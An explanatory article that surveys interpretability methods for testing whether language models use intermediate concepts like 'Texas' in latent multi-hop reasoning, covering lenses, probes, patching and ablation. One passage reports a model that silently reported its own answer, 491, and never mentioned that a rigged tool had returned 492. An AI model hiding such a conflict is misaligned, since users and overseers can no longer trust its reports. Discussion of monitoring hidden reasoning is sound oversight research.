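# Testing Whether Language Models Use Intermediate Concepts in Multi-Step Reasoning

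## The question and the rival explanations

A language model predicts how a text continues, one small piece at a time. Some continuations depend on more than one fact. To complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a person would recall that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024, answers "Austin" without first writing "Texas". In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked whether the model takes the two steps internally or has memorised the completion from a similar sentence in its training text.

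Latent reasoning is reasoning that a model carries out in its internal activity without writing it down. In the Dallas question, Texas is the intermediate concept because a step-by-step solution passes through it, although neither the question nor the answer names it. Researchers who work on factual questions also call it the bridge entity. Each step is a hop, and the sequence from Dallas through Texas to Austin is a chain. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats each hop as a function that turns one entity into the next, so the Dallas question becomes capital(state(Dallas)) = Austin. A model may apply the two functions in turn, or it may have learned the composed function, from a city directly to its state capital, as a single association.

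There are at least four ways the model could arrive at "Austin". It could retrieve Texas and use it to retrieve Austin. It could associate Dallas directly with Austin, since the two names often occur near each other and near the word "capital". *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, reports that models frequently use such shortcuts. The model could also do both at once, as Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Or it could use an intermediate concept that the experimenter did not have in mind. For example, it might go from Dallas to a group of large Texan cities, then use the word "capital" to pick out Austin, without retrieving Texas itself.

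The difference matters for editing, generalisation and oversight. Suppose an engineer edits a model's stored knowledge so that the capital of Texas becomes Houston. A model that answers through Texas should now complete the Dallas sentence with "Houston", while a model with a direct link will still produce "Austin". Edits do carry over badly. *SUIT* (2025) reports results for three editing methods on 100 edits from RippleEdits, a benchmark for the consequences of an edited fact. All three scored zero on one of the benchmark's two composition measures and between 0.256 and 0.497 on the other. Shortcuts are only one possible cause, because an edit can also store the new fact in a form that the second hop does not use, a problem that *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) addresses. A model that reasons in two reusable steps should also handle pairings that never occurred in training,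 which a model relying on memorised pairings cannot do. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026), models could name a person's friend and give that friend's birthday, but for a held-out group of people they mostly failed when a single question asked for the birthday of the person's friend. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) point out in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* that written reasoning may let people supervise capable AI agents. People can inspect unwritten reasoning only if the intermediate concepts can be found inside the model and are actually used to produce the answer.

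### One forward pass

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or special characters. For each token position, it keeps a vector, or long list of numbers, called the residual stream. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes this vector as a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to. At the start, the vector at the "Dallas" position encodes little more than which token is there. The model's layers then run in a fixed order, each adding to the vectors.

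A layer has two main parts, attention and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Attention moves information between positions, and can carry information about Dallas forward to the final "is". The MLP works within a single position, and much of the recall of stored facts seems to happen there. The vector at one layer and one position is called an activation. A concept such as Texas, if the model represents it, is a pattern in some of these activations.

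After the last layer, the model rescales the activation at the last position and multiplies it by a fixed matrix, the unembedding, to get one score for every token in the vocabulary. The score of "Austin" is the dot product u · h, where h is the rescaled activation and u is the matrix row for "Austin". The model then converts the scores into probabilities. One run from input text to scores is called a forward pass.

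In this design, information travels only from earlier layers to later ones and from earlier positions to later ones, so a model that uses Texas to find Austin must represent Texas some layers before it looks up the capital. Every layer also adds to the same vector, so several routes can each contribute part of the score for "Austin". *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) found such additive behaviour in the recall of single facts, so a mixture of chain and shortcut would not be surprising.

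### The explanations as causal graphs

Here x is the question, z is the intermediate concept and y is the answer. An arrow from one to another means that changing the first, with everything else held fixed, changes the second. The chain is x → z → y, and the direct association is x → y. When both operate, the graph has all three arrows. A route through some other concept w is x → w → y. A graph with x → z and x → y, but no arrow from z to y, can look like the chain. In that case the model represents Texas, but Texas has no influence on the answer.

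*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) defines the effects in these drawings as quantities. In Pearl's example, a drug for a disease causes headaches, which patients treat with aspirin. The aspirin also affects the disease, so the drug acts on the disease both directly and through the aspirin. In the Dallas question, Texas corresponds to the aspirin.

Let x be the question about Dallas and x′ the same question about Oakland. Let Z(x) be the value the intermediate concept takes when the model reads x: Z(x) is Texas and Z(x′) is California. Let Y(x, z) measure the answer when the model reads x while an experimenter holds the intermediate concept at z. A convenient measure is the score of "Sacramento" minus the score of "Austin". Then:

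- **Total effect** = Y(x′, Z(x′)) − Y(x, Z(x)). Replace Dallas with Oakland and let everything else follow.
- **Direct effect** = Y(x′, Z(x)) − Y(x, Z(x)). Replace Dallas with Oakland, but hold the intermediate concept at Texas.
- **Indirect effect** = Y(x, Z(x′)) − Y(x, Z(x)). Leave Dallas in the question, but set the intermediate concept to California.

Pearl calls these direct and indirect effects "natural" because the experimenter holds z at a value the system would have reached by itself under one of the two inputs. They are hard to measure in patients, since nobody can observe the same person both treated and untreated, but the same language model can be run on both inputs. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) used this to study gender bias. In their worked example, a model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4% after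 "The nurse said that". With "man" in place of "nurse", the probabilities were 31.5% and 2.4%. To measure a component's indirect effect, they kept "nurse" in the text and set only that component to the value it takes for "man". Replacing Texas with California in the model's internal state, while leaving the Dallas prompt unchanged, measures the same kind of effect.

Pearl shows that the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect in linear systems, but may not in other systems. Suppose Y is 1 if the model outputs "Sacramento" and 0 otherwise, and the total effect of changing Dallas to Oakland is 1. If either route alone is enough to produce "Sacramento", the direct and indirect effects are both 1 and sum to 2. If both routes are needed, both effects are 0. A swap that leaves the answer unchanged is therefore weaker evidence against the chain than it seems. In general, the total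 effect of going from x to x′ equals the indirect effect of that change minus the direct effect of the reverse change, from x′ to x. Vig and colleagues found that the effects in their gender experiments did roughly add up to the total, which they called surprising for a nonlinear model.

"Direct" here means only that a path does not pass through the chosen z. A path through a cluster of Texan cities counts as direct with respect to Texas, however many steps it takes. Holding z fixed leaves the arrow x → y in operation. In a neural network, though, that arrow stands for many physical components, and an experimenter who can find them can switch them off.

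### What each explanation predicts

The table gives predictions for ideal experiments, in which the readout is always correct and each intervention changes only its target. "Blocking the direct route" means blocking every route that bypasses Texas.

| Explanation | Graph | (a) Read out z | (b) Swap Texas for California | (c) Remove Texas | (d) Block the direct route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through Texas only | x → z → y | Texas present | "Sacramento" | "Austin" lost | "Austin" stays |
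| Direct association only | x → y | Texas absent | No Texas to swap | "Austin" stays | "Austin" lost |
| Direct association, Texas a by-product | x → y and x → z | Texas present | "Austin" stays | "Austin" stays | "Austin" lost |
| Both at once | x → z → y and x → y | Texas present | Shift towards "Sacramento"; the stronger route wins | "Austin" weaker, may survive | "Austin" weaker, may survive |
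| Different intermediate concept | x → w → y | Texas absent, or a by-product | "Austin" stays | "Austin" stays | "Austin" lost |

No single column is enough to separate the explanations. A readout can show that the model represents Texas, but not whether it uses that representation. A successful swap rules out an unused representation, but columns (c) and (d) are needed to test whether a direct route is also operating. The last row is the most difficult case, because a model that goes through w can give the same results as a model with a direct association until somebody guesses what w is and repeats the experiments with w in place of z.

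Every row ends in "Austin" when nobody intervenes. Correct answers show only Y(x, Z(x)), the output for the Dallas question with its own intermediate concept. The rows differ on combinations such as Y(x, Z(x′)), the output for the Dallas question with California as the intermediate concept, which no ordinary prompt produces. Asking about several hundred more cities does not help if a memorised list of cities and capitals would cover them too. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) poses the same puzzle with a prompt that lists "Sydney, Canberra. Nantes, Paris." and then gives Oshawa. A model could reach the right continuation, Ottawa, by way of Canada or directly from the city. Gemma-2-27B, an open model from Google, does well on such puzzles with twenty examples in the prompt, but its accuracy is equally compatible with either strategy.

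Improvements in accuracy are no easier to interpret. In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, Merin (2026) examined Ouro-1.4B, a model that can run its stack of layers up to four times before answering. Its accuracy on school mathematics problems rises from 6.5% after one run to 23% after four. Almost all of the gain comes with the second run, which also improves the model's results on tests that involve no arithmetic. The extra runs may therefore be working out intermediate results, or they may be improving the model's answers in a more general way.

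### Decodable, computed and used

Three claims about Texas sound alike but need different evidence. Texas is *decodable* if a readout, a procedure that guesses which concepts an activation carries, can recover it. Texas was *computed* for this question if the model worked it out because the question called for it. Texas was *used* if the answer depended on it, that is, if the arrow z → y exists.

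Decodability is the easiest to establish. Researchers usually test for it with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a concept from activations. Vig and colleagues objected that a probe yields only a correlation, because an activation may contain the information by coincidence, and that it is hard to separate what the model has learned from what the probe has learned. For example, a probe trained on enough city names could learn which state each city is in, then predict Texas from an activation that encodes only Dallas. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) credits amnesic probing, a method from 2021, with making the point experimentally. The method removes the information a probe relies on and measures how the model's behaviour changes. The probe's accuracy turned out to be a poor guide to how much the information mattered.

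In *Represented Is Not Computed*, Darade and Thorat (2026) trained small models to report one digit of a number N written in base B, where D is the digit's position. The textbook formula, ⌊N / Bᴰ⌋ mod B, is to divide N by Bᴰ, round down, and take the remainder after dividing by B. The quotient N / Bᴰ corresponds to Texas as the intermediate concept. The models answered 99.83% of held-out number-and-base combinations correctly, and probes recovered the quotient from the activations at the D token with an R² of 0.96, where 1 is perfect. However, the probes also did well on untrained networks with random weights, in some cases nearly as well as on the trained models.

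Darade and Thorat then replaced what the output positions read from the D token with what they would have read in another prompt. If the other prompt differed only in N, or only in B, no answer changed. If it differed only in D, the model gave the other prompt's answer in 99.84% of cases. A quotient would have changed with any of the three, so this route carried D alone. This conclusion applies only to that route, but a wider search for the connections that matter also found that N, B and D stay mostly separate and combine late, near the output.

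A concept can also be present in the model even if the question didn't prompt it. Given "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", a model looks up basketball at the name, and *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* notes that it also looks up Chicago. This fits older work on recall. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) describes how the subject's token gathers attributes before attention extracts the one needed to complete the sentence, and *Summing Up the Facts* identifies attention heads (separate units within the attention part of a layer) that extract facts about a subject regardless of the stated relation. Texas may well appear at the "Dallas" token even in a sentence about the city's football team. Showing that the Dallas question prompted it would require a comparison with prompts that mention Dallas but don't require the state.

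*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* includes a comparison of this type. When a Claude model continued a passage with fixed line widths, it broke the lines at about the right place, but no character count appeared in the readout. Numbers did appear when a question asked for the count or its first letter.

Even if the model recalls Texas automatically every time it processes Dallas, later layers could still read that representation, and the result would still be a chain. Showing that they use it requires evidence from intervention. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) makes it a general rule for the field that researchers must link information found in a model to later activity or behaviour, most commonly by removing or changing that information. Readouts can also miss information that a model uses. In *Causality ≠ Decodability,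 and Vice Versa* (2025), a study of image models that count objects, replacing certain middle-layer activations changed the predicted count even though probes recovered little about the count from them.

The study in this literature closest to the Dallas question found both situations within one forward pass. Merin gave Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, prompts of the form "The capital of the country where the city of X is located is". At the city's own token, replacing the activation with one from a city in another country changed the answer to that country's capital in 82–84% of prompts. Replacing only the part that encodes the country had the same effect in 79% of 1,038 pairs, so the model uses the country there. At the last token of the prompt, just before the answer and where researchers usually place their probes, a simple readout identified the country with 92–100% accuracy from layer 12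 on. But replacing the entire activation at that position, at any layer tested up to layer 20, did not change the answer.

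## Reading an intermediate concept from the model's activations

The country that Merin identified was present in the activation at the prompt's last token, but changing that activation had no effect on the answer. A readout can show whether a concept is present, but not whether changing the activation would affect the answer. Researchers use several methods to translate an activation's unlabelled numbers into a word such as "Texas", and these methods rest on different assumptions about how a model stores concepts.

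### The logit lens

In 2020 a writer who goes by the name nostalgebraist proposed taking the steps that end a forward pass and applying them to the activation h_l of an earlier layer l:

logit lens(h_l) = softmax(W_U norm(h_l))

Here norm is the rescaling, W_U is the unembedding matrix, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. The result is the prediction the model would make if the layers after l added nothing. The logit lens needs no training, and sorting the probabilities gives a ranked list of words for each layer and position.

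Hugging Face's *J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article, gives a small example using Gemma 3 4B, an open model with 34 layers. The prompt was "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". Starting at layer 15, the list first contained ordinary continuations such as "been", "not" and "a". "Spider" and "legs" appeared after layer 26, and "eight" appeared at layer 29.

The method assumes that every layer stores concepts in the format the last layer uses. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) object that intermediate layers may organise information very differently. If the pattern for "spider" at layer 15 does not align with the row for "spider" in W_U, the list will contain unrelated fragments even though the layer represents the concept.

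The tuned lens corrects for the mismatch by fitting a matrix W_l and an offset b_l for each layer, so that softmax(W_U(W_l h_l + b_l)) comes as close as possible to the model's final prediction. This helps predict the answer from early layers but makes the intermediate step harder to find. Gurnee and colleagues compared the two lenses in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the July 2026 paper that introduced the Jacobian lens. On a question with Mars as the intermediate concept and "red" as the answer, the tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38% of the way through the model onwards. "Mars" appeared at some layers but ranked lower. In the earliest layers, the tuned lens's advantage in predicting the output came almost entirely from the offset b_l, which doesn't depend on the activation.

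### Trained probes and control tasks

Researchers train a probe for a concept they have chosen beforehand. To look for US states, they would collect activations from many prompts, label each with the correct state, and fit a matrix W and an offset b so that

ŷ = softmax(W h_l + b)

gives the right state as often as possible. They then test the probe on new activations. A probe of this linear kind assumes that each state corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, but it does not assume that the direction matches anything in the output layer. It can therefore find concepts in layers where the logit lens returns noise.

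A probe may do the inference itself, by memorising which city goes with which state. Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks in 2019 to measure this risk. For the Dallas question, a control task would assign each city a fixed random state, so that Dallas always goes with Ohio and Seattle with Georgia. Nothing in the model links Dallas to Ohio, so a probe that learns these labels has memorised them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. A probe that scores 95% on real states and 90% on random states has a selectivity of 5 points, so its 95% is poor evidence that the activation contains the state. The 95% would be much stronger evidence if the probe scored only 20% on the random states.

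Control tasks don't catch every case where the probe, rather than the model, works out the concept. An activation might encode Dallas's approximate location, and a probe could learn which locations are in which states. It would do well on the real labels and badly on the random ones, so its selectivity would be high even though the model had never represented Texas. More generally, Barez and colleagues point out that a property can be computable from a representation that doesn't encode it. They recommend simple probes, a comparison with probes trained on random representations, and scores that penalise complexity as well as errors.

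Gurnee and colleagues built their probes for intermediate concepts by averaging activations rather than training a classifier. For each concept, they took the average over prompts that implied it through different clues and asked different questions about it, then subtracted the average over all the concepts. The vector for China, for example, depends less on any one clue or question, because those vary across the prompts while the concept stays the same.

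### Patchscopes

Instead of training a decoder, researchers can use the language model as one. Ghandeharioun and colleagues introduced this method, Patchscopes, in 2024. It takes an activation from one prompt and pastes it into a second prompt that encourages the model to put its content into words. One such inspection prompt is "cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello; ?". The pattern leads the model to repeat whatever stands before the arrow. In symbols, the description of the activation h_l,t from layer l and position t is

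f(p[h_l\*,t\* ← h_l,t])

where f is the model, p is the inspection prompt, and l\* and t\* are the layer and position at which the pasted activation replaces the original one.

A researcher would run the model on the Dallas question and save the activation at "Dallas". They would then run the model on the inspection prompt, replace the activation at the question mark with the saved one, and let the remaining layers finish. If the model continues with "Texas", the saved activation may have represented Texas.

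The method assumes that the model can process an activation somewhere it would never normally occur. Barez and colleagues warn that pasting can push the model into unfamiliar internal states, which may distort or lose part of the content. A more serious problem for multi-step questions is that the layers after the paste can carry out a hop of their own. In the survey's example, a researcher pastes the activation for "United Kingdom" into a prompt about a country's largest city and checks whether the model produces "London". This is a reasonable test of whether the activation encodes the United Kingdom, but it doesn't show that the original activation contained London. Similarly, an activation that encoded only Dallas could yield "Texas".

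Training a model to answer questions about activations makes the pasted input less unfamiliar, but the model can still reconstruct the original prompt from the activation and reason from there. Barez and colleagues cite recent studies that found this problem severe and widespread in existing systems.

### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens keeps the cheap, fixed form of the logit lens and adds a correction for the layers it skips. Suppose a researcher changes the activation at layer l and position t very slightly. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final activation at that position and at later ones. The Jacobian, written ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_l,t, is the matrix of derivatives that describes this: each entry gives the change in one number of the final activation at position t′ per unit of change in one number of the earlier activation. Gurnee and colleagues computed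 these matrices on a thousand passages of ordinary text, each 128 tokens long, and averaged them:

J_l = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_l,t], over prompts, positions t, and positions t′ ≥ t

This gives one matrix per layer. The readout applies it to an activation and then finishes as the logit lens does:

Jacobian lens(h_l) = softmax(W_U norm(J_l h_l))

Replacing J_l with the identity matrix, which leaves the activation unchanged, gives the logit lens back.

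Averaging is needed because a Jacobian from a single prompt mixes a pattern's general effect on which words the model produces with the way the model uses that pattern in that prompt. In the Dallas question, a Texas pattern that takes part in the reasoning would raise the score of "Austin". A Jacobian from that prompt alone could therefore translate the Texas pattern as "Austin", confusing the intermediate concept with the answer. Over a thousand unrelated passages, few of which call for a state capital, the most consistent effect of a Texas pattern should be to make the word "Texas" more likely, either immediately or later in the text. Gurnee and colleagues found that averaging over as few as ten passages beat the logit lens and the tuned lens.

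Hugging Face tested the spider prompt on Gemma and found that the Jacobian lens showed "spiders" at layer 21 and ranked it first at layers 22 to 24, several layers before the logit lens showed anything similar. Gurnee and colleagues ran a larger comparison on six sets of prompts with known intermediate concepts. The Jacobian lens recovered more of these concepts than either alternative on all six sets, although its lead over the logit lens was modest on multi-hop questions.

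In their clearest example, which has two intermediate steps, Claude Opus 4.5 correctly completes "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49. A person would work out 4 + 17 = 21, then 21 × 2 = 42, then 42 + 7 = 49. Gurnee and colleagues tracked the rank of 21, 42 and 49 in the readout at the last token. None of them was visible in roughly the first third of the model. All three then rose together until about 71% of the way through, where they separated. The number 21 reached the top first, 42 reached it about 8% of the model's depth later, and 49 reached it only in the final layers.

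The joint rise calls for caution, since 49 was already rising before 21 reached first place. The numbers do, however, peak in the order of the calculation. Gurnee and colleagues also replaced activations at various depths and found that the model depended on the numbers in the same order. In some tasks, the answer becomes visible before the intermediate concept, and in others no intermediate concept becomes visible.

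### Scoring how visible a concept is

Hugging Face points out that a list with "spider" near the top looks convincing partly because the reader already knows what should be there. It is safer to choose the word beforehand and compute a score such as reciprocal rank, which is 1 divided by the word's place on the list. Suppose "Texas" comes first for one prompt, fourth for a second and fiftieth for a third. The reciprocal ranks are 1, 0.25 and 0.02, with a mean of about 0.42. The mean of the ranks themselves would be about 18, which mostly reflects the one bad result. Moving from second place to first adds 0.5 to the reciprocal rank, while moving from hundredth to fiftieth adds only 0.01.

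Gurnee and colleagues used this score to track how strongly an injected concept appeared in the model's output. To compare lenses, they used pass@k, the fraction of intermediate concepts that rank in the top k. They chose one token position per prompt and counted a concept as a success if it ranked in the top k at any layer. In the Texas example, pass@1 is one third and pass@5 is two thirds.

Searching more lists makes a good score more likely to occur by chance. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a randomly ordered list has a 1 in 10,000 chance of placing a given word in its top ten. If a researcher searches 25 layers at each of 20 positions, or 500 lists, the chance of finding the word in at least one top ten rises to about 5%. Real lists are not random, and words related to the prompt will appear near the top far more often than this, so "Ohio" or "Oklahoma" is a better comparison for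 "Texas" than an arbitrary word.

### False positives

Related words can appear in the readout even when no reasoning requires them. When Gurnee and colleagues had a model read lists of words, the Jacobian lens showed "whale", "fish", "swimming", "submarine" and "ocean" after the single word "shark", though almost none of them had appeared in the list. "Texas" could likewise appear after "Dallas" without the model using it in its reasoning. Instructions can also make a concept appear. When the researchers told a model to ignore a concept while copying an unrelated sentence, the concept appeared more often than when they didn't mention it, but less often than when they told the model to think about it.

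One remedy is to keep the text the same and change the task. In one experiment by Gurnee and colleagues, a passage led up to an adjective. When the question before the passage asked for the next word, the model answered "unacceptable", and "adjective" appeared nowhere in the readout. When the question asked for the next word's part of speech, "adjective" or a related word appeared at three positions in the passage. The passage alone cannot explain the difference, but the wording of the question might, because "part of speech" is associated with "adjective". Gurnee and colleagues also found that mentioning a concept can bring it into the readout almost as strongly as an instruction to focus on it.

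For the Dallas question, the comparison prompt could be "Dallas is a large city, and the capital of the state of Ohio is", which uses much the same words but can be completed without Texas. If the model retrieved "Texas" because the original question required it, "Texas" should be clearly less visible in the activations for the comparison prompt.

Numbers need similar care because the readout can include nearby values. When a model silently counted the characters in a 40-character line, the readout showed "forty", but also 39, 41, 43, "thirty" and "fifty". An intermediate value that appears among its neighbours may reflect only a rough estimate, so a researcher should check that it ranks above them.

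### False negatives

The Jacobian lens has one direction for each token in the vocabulary, so it can identify only concepts that a single token can express. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of "prompt injection", which appears as two separate words that the reader has to put back together. For a question about the capital of the state containing Albuquerque, the intermediate concept is New Mexico, but the readout would show "New", which fits several states, and "Mexico", which is also a country. The researchers have methods for deriving directions for longer phrases but expect these can be improved. Their comparison of the three lenses used only single-token concepts, so it does not measure how often the Jacobian lens misses concepts with longer names.

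Some concepts have no name, such as the group of large Texan cities that could take the place of Texas in the chain. That group might show up as various city names, or not at all. Even familiar concepts can be hard to find. Small numbers were only weakly visible in some of the tests by Gurnee and colleagues, who could not tell whether the model handled them elsewhere or used a representation of them that did not match the directions for the number words.

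A list of tokens also omits the relations between them. If "spider", "legs" and "eight" all appear, the readout does not show which belongs with which. This matters for a question about two people or two countries, where the model could represent the right concepts but attach them to the wrong person or country.

The Jacobian lens returns mostly noise in the first third of the layers. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that these layers may contain nothing the model could put into words, or may contain such content in a form the averaged matrix cannot decode. If the second explanation is right, a model could retrieve "Texas" in an early layer without the lens ever showing it.

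### Why the early layers are noisy, and a proposed correction

Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, published a mathematical analysis in August that supports the second explanation, at least in part. They let f(h) stand for the average of the final activations, at the current position and later ones, that follow from an activation h. The true f is curved, and the lens replaces it with a single matrix. Measured by squared error over typical text, the best possible matrix is the one that linear regression would give:

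W\* = Cov(f(h), h) Cov(h)⁻¹

By Stein's lemma, a result from statistics, the average Jacobian is exactly W\* if activations follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. The average is then the best linear summary of f over the whole distribution, even though each derivative describes only small changes around one activation.

The first error arises because real activations are not exactly Gaussian. The gap is W\* − J_l = E[(f(h) − E[f(h)]) r(h)ᵀ], where r(h) measures the departure from a Gaussian distribution and is zero when there is none. The second error comes from the curvature of f, which no matrix can reproduce. Yan and colleagues found that both errors on Qwen3-8B, an open model, were largest in the early layers and shrank towards the output, so at least some of the early noise comes from the lens. Early layers may also hold fewer nameable concepts, but the analysis does not test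 for that.

Yan and colleagues also measured how much each pair of positions contributes to the average. They defined the energy of a pair as ‖∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_l,t‖², the squared size of its Jacobian. A small share of pairs accounted for most of the energy. Many of these linked a position to itself or a near neighbour, which mainly helps to predict the next token. Others involved a few positions that influenced many later ones or were influenced by many earlier ones. Since the original lens gives every pair equal weight, they proposed discarding the low-energy pairs as noise and averaging only the top 10% to 20%.

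They tested the proposal by counting the layer-position pairs where a token of the intermediate concept was among the top ten.

| Position pairs kept | Multi-hop questions | Order of operations | Multilingual | Average of six tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 16.58 | 12.82 | 40.07 | 18.71 |
| Top 20% | 16.35 | 17.36 | 48.40 | 22.14 |
| Top 10% | 15.78 | 18.26 | 47.38 | 22.00 |
| Top 1% | 13.26 | 11.82 | 31.56 | 16.45 |

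The correction made concepts more visible on average, but not on multi-hop questions, the task closest to the Dallas example. The count also doesn't penalize false positives, so a lens that displayed more associated words would score higher whether or not the model had computed them.

Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, started from a similar diagnosis. They group the activations at each layer into clusters, fit a separate Jacobian to each cluster, and combine the Jacobians using learned weights that mostly discard the noisy clusters. The result, the J++ lens, is still one matrix per layer. In their tests, it showed intermediate concepts more reliably than the original lens, though they present the work as preliminary.

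### Natural language autoencoders

A description in sentences could name concepts that no single token expresses, such as New Mexico or a group of Texan cities. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two language models to produce such descriptions. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation h in place of one token of its prompt and writes a description d. The second, the reconstructor, is trained to rebuild h from d alone. Training lowers the average of ‖h − AR(d)‖², where AR(d) is the rebuilt activation, which rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that preserve the information in h.

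Reconstruction quality is measured as the fraction of variance explained, where 1 means perfect reconstruction and 0 means no better than always guessing the average activation. Both models first train on text summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which brings the value to about 0.3 to 0.4. Further training raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8. Paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering them or translating them into French reduced the quality only slightly, which suggests that the verbalizer was not hiding much information in a private code.

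In one of their cases, a user gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and asked it to use a code tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before the tool ran and had relied on that intermediate result. A separate method, which traces how internal features influence one another, also showed signs of an answer ending in 91 while the model was reading the problem.

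The descriptions are often wrong in detail. One description of a text about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the text did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than names and quotations, and that claims which recurred over several tokens were more likely to be true. These findings cover only claims about the model's input text, which the researchers could check. An intermediate concept is by definition missing from that text. A description of the Dallas prompt that mentioned Texas would fail a check against the prompt even if the model had retrieved Texas. The mention of Texas could equally come from the verbalizer, which has also learned where Dallas is.

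Anthropic uses such tools with similar reservations. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reported on 3 December that its interpretability team had moved from trying to explain networks completely to work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months, partly because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Translating internal activity into text works well enough for Anthropic to base production monitors on it, but the team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary defence.

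### Presence without use

If a readout made none of these errors and found Texas in the model's activations on the Dallas question, that would rule out only one of the five explanations set out earlier, the direct association in which the model never represents Texas.

The Jacobian lens doesn't establish that the model uses a concept in a particular prompt, even though its matrix consists of causal effects. Those effects are averaged over a thousand other passages, so they show what a Texas pattern tends to do to the model's output, and the model may not use the pattern in this prompt. Gurnee and colleagues found an example of this with passages written in Spanish. The word "Spanish" appeared in the readout about as often when the model was continuing the passage as when it was naming a famous author who wrote in that language. Replacing the Spanish pattern with the French one changed the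 author from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but the continuation stayed in fluent Spanish.

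## Changing the intermediate concept and watching the answer

Replacing the Spanish pattern with the French one is an example of an intervention. An intervention changes the activations during the forward pass without changing the text of the question. The later layers then compute an answer from the altered activations.

### Ablation, patching and swaps

Ablation removes a concept. The researcher first needs a direction v for it, such as the vector that the Jacobian lens assigns to the word "Texas". The part of an activation h that lies along v is (v · h / ‖v‖²) v, so the activation without it is

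h′ = h − (v · h / ‖v‖²) v

If "Austin" then loses most of its probability, the answer depended on what the researcher removed.

Ablation can also remove many concepts at once. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active lens directions at every token position, except those for words the model was about to output. Under the heaviest ablation, Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on two-hop questions fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Its scores on multiple-choice questions and on finding an answer in a passage barely changed, so the ablation had not impaired all of the model's abilities. Performance on school mathematics problems also fell much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. However, removing ten concepts together does not show which of them the answer depended on.

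In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on the question about Oakland and saves an activation, then runs it on the question about Dallas and replaces the matching activation with the saved one. This is also called an interchange intervention, with Dallas as the base input and Oakland as the source. If the saved activation encodes the state, the answer should change to "Sacramento". But a whole activation may also encode the city, so the answer could change because the model now processes Oakland instead of Dallas. Merin reduced this problem by replacing only the part that encodes the country.

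A concept swap is narrower still. Gurnee and colleagues take the lens vectors of two words, v_s for the source concept (Texas) and v_t for the target concept (California). They find the amounts c_s and c_t for which c_s v_s + c_t v_t comes closest to the activation, and exchange the two amounts. Written out, the new activation is

h′ = h + (c_s − c_t)(v_t − v_s)

The swap leaves everything in h outside these two directions unchanged. It changes the activation a lot when Texas is much more active than California, because c_s − c_t is large, and the change shrinks to zero as the two become equally active.

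### Necessity and sufficiency

Ablation tests whether the model needs a concept to reach the answer. Patching and swapping test whether changing the concept is enough to change the answer while the rest of the prompt stays the same. When the model uses both a chain through the concept and a direct association, the concept can fail the ablation test but pass the patching or swapping test.

In *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, Huang and Wang (2026) ran both tests on the same examples, using models that process images as well as text. They showed a model a national flag and asked for the country's capital, so the country was the intermediate concept. They also asked the same question with a plain grey image, which gave the model no way to identify the country. For the necessity test, they replaced the country component in the flag run with its value from the grey run and checked whether the answer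 became wrong. For the sufficiency test, they copied the country component from the flag run into the grey run and checked whether the correct capital appeared.

Huang and Wang described each country with up to 35 directions in Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model. Copying the component along these directions into the grey run recovered about 85% of the capitals, but the component was both necessary and sufficient in only 15% of the examples. In most cases, then, the model could still find the capital after losing the component. It may have had another route from the flag to the capital, or used information about the country that the chosen directions missed. Huang and Wang repeated the test with 25 directions on nine models from three families. In every family, the component was necessary less often in the larger models.

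### The success rate of interchange interventions

Causal abstraction, a framework that Geiger and colleagues introduced for neural networks in 2021, uses patching to test a complete hypothesis about how a network computes its answer. The researcher writes the hypothesis as a small program. For the Dallas question, the program looks up the state that contains the city and then the capital of that state. The researcher also proposes which activations in the network correspond to the program's "state" variable, and makes the same replacement in the program and the network. If the program is processing Dallas and the researcher replaces its state with the one it computed for Oakland, it outputs "Sacramento". The network should also output "Sacramento" if the hypothesis is correct.

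The success rate, usually called interchange intervention accuracy, is the fraction of input pairs on which the two outputs agree:

accuracy = (number of pairs (b, s) for which N(b, z ← z(s)) = capital(state(s))) / (number of pairs)

Here b is the base city, s is the source city, and N(b, z ← z(s)) is the network's answer for b after the researcher replaces the proposed activations z with their values for s. An accuracy of 100% would mean that, on every pair tested, the activations had the same effect on the answer as the program's state variable.

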